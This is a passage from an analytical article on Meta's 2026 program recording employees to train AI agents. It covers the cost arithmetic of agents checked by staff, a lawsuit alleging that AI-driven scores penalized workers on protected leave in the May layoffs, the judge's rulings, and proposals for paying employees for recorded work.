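**Reliability and cost.** An agent can reduce the need for staff long before it can work alone. Suppose a task takes an employee 20 minutes and the employee costs $1 a minute. An agent attempts the task for $2, and the employee checks every result and redoes the failures. If the checks catch every error, the cost depends on the agent's success rate and on how long a check takes:

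| Agent's success rate | Time to check | Average cost per task | Employee's time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | $20 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes | $9 | 7 minutes |
| 60% | 5 minutes | $15 | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 15 minutes | $19 | 17 minutes |
| 60% | 15 minutes | $25 | 23 minutes |

In the second row, seven people could do the work of 20. In the fourth, the agent succeeds just as often but saves hardly any time, because checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the task. A filled-in form is usually quick to check, but a legal analysis or a change to a payments system may not be.

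In April, Meta was urging staff to use agents even where this slowed them down. By late June it had moved to cap employees' use of AI, according to The State of AI, after a period of "tokenmaxxing" in which people ran up as much use as they could. (Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and price AI use.) The cap suggests that agents did not clearly pay for themselves on every task. It is weak evidence about what agents cost when people use them sensibly, because Meta had encouraged people to maximize their use and much of that use may have been wasteful.

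If agents make each worker 25% more productive, a company can do the same work with 20% fewer people, or 25% more work with the same number. The choice depends mainly on whether it has a use for the extra work. Meta can probably always find another product for its engineers to build, but it has little use for more expense reports.

The danger therefore seems greater in administrative jobs, where people also spend much of the day filling in forms and navigating menus, the skills MCI was supposed to teach AI agents. In May, Meta cut thousands of jobs and moved thousands of people into new work.

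I find the general argument for replacement plausible, at least for office work that is easy to check. The argument that MCI in particular would lead to replacement is much weaker. The program ran for about two months, and other companies built better computer-use agents without any known equivalent. Even if every Meta employee had refused to be recorded, the company could still have bought a competitor's agent. Refusing might have kept them from contributing to their own replacement without making it any less likely.

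### The lawsuit over who lost their jobs

Twenty-six current and former employees sued Meta on July 13 in a federal court in Northern California over how it selected people for the May layoffs. All had received layoff notices and filed anonymously. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) reports that each had taken, requested or received approval for legally protected leave in the previous 24 months.

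About half of the 26 employees had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that eight women had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men had taken parental leave, and one woman had cared for a relative. One of the others alleges that a manager discouraged him from taking medical leave by warning that he would be selected for the layoffs if he took it.

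The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a "constellation" of AI systems "to score, rank, and select employees", as Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes from the complaint. Their list includes:

- the Metamate assistant
- the "second brain" agents
- data from monitoring keystrokes and other activity
- dashboards of how many AI tokens each employee used
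- performance rankings produced with the help of algorithms

They also say that Meta's dashboards sorted employees into categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled" by how far they had adopted its tools.

### How an activity score can penalize leave

The federal Family and Medical Leave Act lets eligible workers take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as a serious illness or a new child. Employers may not count that leave against them. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* explains that an automated system can do so without anyone intending it, because a person on leave produces less for the system to count.

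Here is an invented example covering half a year:

| Employee | Weeks worked | Activity per week worked | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took no leave | 26 | 100 | 2,600 |
| Took 12 weeks' leave | 14 | 120 | 1,680 |

The second employee does 20% more per week worked, but her total is 35% lower. If Meta ranked people by the total and dismissed those at the bottom, she would be much more likely to lose her job than her less productive colleague. This would be true even if the system had no record of her leave or the reason for it.

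Dividing the total by weeks worked would fix the problem in this example. It would not help someone whose disability slows their typing, because their weekly figure would also be lower. It also would not fully correct a score for adopting AI tools, since someone returning from three months away may have to learn a new tool that colleagues already know well.

The plaintiffs say something similar happened with Checkpoint, a performance system they claim relied mainly on AI adoption. According to Finet, they allege many employees' scores fell sharply after a vacation or protected leave. This should be fairly easy to test if Meta has kept the scores from before and after each absence.

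The plaintiffs also rely on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately burdens a protected group and the employer doesn't need it for the job. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave, so a score that falls during leave would tend to hurt them more. Ortutay and Olson write that the Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but that workers can still bring them on their own.

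The number of plaintiffs is weak evidence of whether Meta's process was biased. Suppose 6,000 employees had taken leave in the past two years. If Meta laid off 10% of its staff without regard to leave, about 600 of these employees would still lose their jobs, and it would be easy to find 26 willing to sue. A difference in dismissal rates would be better evidence, but only Meta has the figures to calculate it. If Meta had dismissed 900 of the 6,000, or 15%, compared with just under 10% of everyone else, it would need to explain the gap.

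The plaintiffs have asked for an independent auditor to examine the inputs and weights behind the layoff selections, recalculate the scores without the effects of leave or disability accommodations, and identify any plaintiff whose selection the new scores would not justify.

### What the plaintiffs say about monitoring

The complaint covers a monitoring program that Meta introduced earlier in 2026 and announced in what the plaintiffs call a low-visibility post by an engineer. These details closely match MCI, although The Next Web's account of the complaint doesn't name the program. The plaintiffs say the program captured keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages, emails and location data.

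No other published description of MCI mentions location data. The plaintiffs also say that at least some teams saw no request for consent, whereas earlier reports described a pop-up on each work laptop. Both accounts could be right if Meta installed the software differently for different teams. The plaintiffs' claim about browser history matches the employee's analysis of the log files, but they may have taken it from her post or from press coverage of it, so it doesn't necessarily confirm her findings.

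The employees allege that Meta used recordings to build AI tools, which is close to what the company announced. They also allege that a productivity score based on activity data from company devices helped determine who lost their jobs. If that is true and the data came from MCI, Meta broke its promise not to use the program to assess performance.

MCI data probably had little effect on who was laid off. The program had run for at most four weeks when the layoffs began, and Meta presumably drew up its list before then. Many of the plaintiffs' absences could have been as much as two years earlier, before MCI could have recorded a drop in their activity. If low activity counted against them, the figures probably came mostly from older monitoring, AI-use dashboards or performance ratings.

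### Meta's response and the judge's rulings

Meta denies the allegations. In court it relied on a declaration by Linh Doan, a human resources director, that "human business leaders" had made the decisions using "documented, neutral criteria" (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*). Meta also denied considering employees' AI use when choosing whom to dismiss or reviewing performance (Wiessner, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*).

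The second denial contradicts the plaintiffs, who say Zuckerberg told staff that reviews would consider how much they used AI. A recording of his remarks or a copy of the review criteria could settle this. The first denial is harder to assess because a vice president who approves layoffs for the bottom 10% of an algorithm's ranking has still made a human decision. Holland & Hart argue that such a review adds little unless the reviewer understands how the ranking works, knows whether it allows for protected absences, and has real authority to override it.

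On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order stopping the dismissals, which were due to take effect from July 22. The plaintiffs had little direct evidence of how Meta chose whom to dismiss because, he wrote, "they were not in the rooms where it happened." He felt bound to accept Meta's account at that stage because he had nothing to rebut it.

He also found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. The plaintiffs' lawyers took this as confirmation that "the core of this case is moving forward". That was rather optimistic, because the phrase means that the claims deserve investigation, which is a lower legal threshold than a likely win.

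The ruling depended mainly on whether the plaintiffs faced harm that money could not repair later. Orrick found that damages or back pay could make up for four of the five kinds of harm they named, including lost health insurance and unvested shares. The exception was immigration status. Four plaintiffs had work visas sponsored by Meta and would have up to 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick ordered Meta to explain why it had selected those four.

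At a hearing on August 24, the judge said that the plaintiffs were also unlikely to get a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would preserve their jobs while they pursued their claims. Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the evidence so far had not persuaded the judge that they would probably win. The judge thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they could also ask for the audit. These were his views at the hearing, not a final order. No court has determined whether Meta used AI to select anyone for dismissal.

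The answer may never become public because the plaintiffs, like most US workers, had agreed to resolve disputes with their employer through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides each case confidentially. Orrick wrote that the exchange of evidence in arbitration would be needed "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants". But Christine Webber, a lawyer not involved in the case, told Wiessner that if one employee proves that a system is biased, "you have no way of sharing that information with other employees."

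A case against Workday, which makes software that employers use to screen job applicants, has remained in open court partly because the applicants never signed an arbitration agreement with the company.

The plaintiffs also allege that Meta failed to do the bias testing required by California's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025, and by a New York City law. The city's law concerns tools for hiring and promotion, so it may not cover layoffs.

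### Taylorism and the value of recorded skill

Platformer compares MCI to Taylorism, the factory management system named after the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. A century ago, managers timed workers with stopwatches and broke skilled jobs into simple motions, which they could speed up or assign to cheaper workers. Meta likewise wanted a detailed record of how skilled people do their jobs, so that AI agents could do part of the work more cheaply.

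Taylor expected to pay workers more for the extra output. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he described a laborer at Bethlehem Steel who loaded 12.5 tons of iron a day. In Taylor's account, after managers began telling the man when to lift and when to rest, he loaded 47.5 tons, almost four times as much, but his daily pay rose only 61%, from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have questioned parts of the story.

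Meta's employees reportedly received no extra pay for being recorded, and if the program worked, the gains in output would come from an agent. The comparison with Taylor fits less well in another respect, because his managers used their measurements to set targets for the workers they timed, while Meta said it would keep MCI data out of performance reviews.

Employees have a reasonable case for being paid for their recordings. AI developers already pay contractors to record demonstrations, which shows that recordings have a market value separate from the work in them. But Meta can argue that it already pays employees for their time, that one person's clicks add almost nothing to a model, and that many employees own shares and will benefit if its agents succeed. The argument about shares is weakest for dismissed employees, who most need the compensation but lose their unvested shares.

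Paying employees for each recorded hour would be simple. An extra $5 an hour would have come to about $1,800 per person over the nine weeks that MCI ran, or $18 million for 10,000 people. Meta could easily afford that, but $1,800 is very little compensation for helping to train a replacement.

A share of the savings would match the harm better. For example, Meta could put 10% of the wages its agents save into a fund and divide it equally among everyone it had recorded, including people it later dismissed. If the agents saved $1 billion a year in wages and Meta had recorded 10,000 people, each would get $10,000 a year. Equal shares would avoid the hopeless task of working out what the model had learned from each person. But someone would still have to decide how much the agents had saved, and Meta would have a strong incentive to choose a low figure.

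*Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, a 2018 paper by the economist Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others, argued that people should be able to organize and bargain over payment for the data that trains AI. Under the contract that the Hollywood actors' union won in 2023, a studio that makes a digital replica of an actor during a production needs the actor's consent to use it in new scenes, and must pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

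That payment works because a replica stands in for one identifiable actor in a particular scene. Employees would need to negotiate as a group, because an agent trained on thousands of them does not stand in for any specific person. Meta's protesters had not asked for group negotiations, and their petition did not mention a price.

Employees with unusual jobs would have the most to bargain with, given Bosworth's preference for variety over volume.
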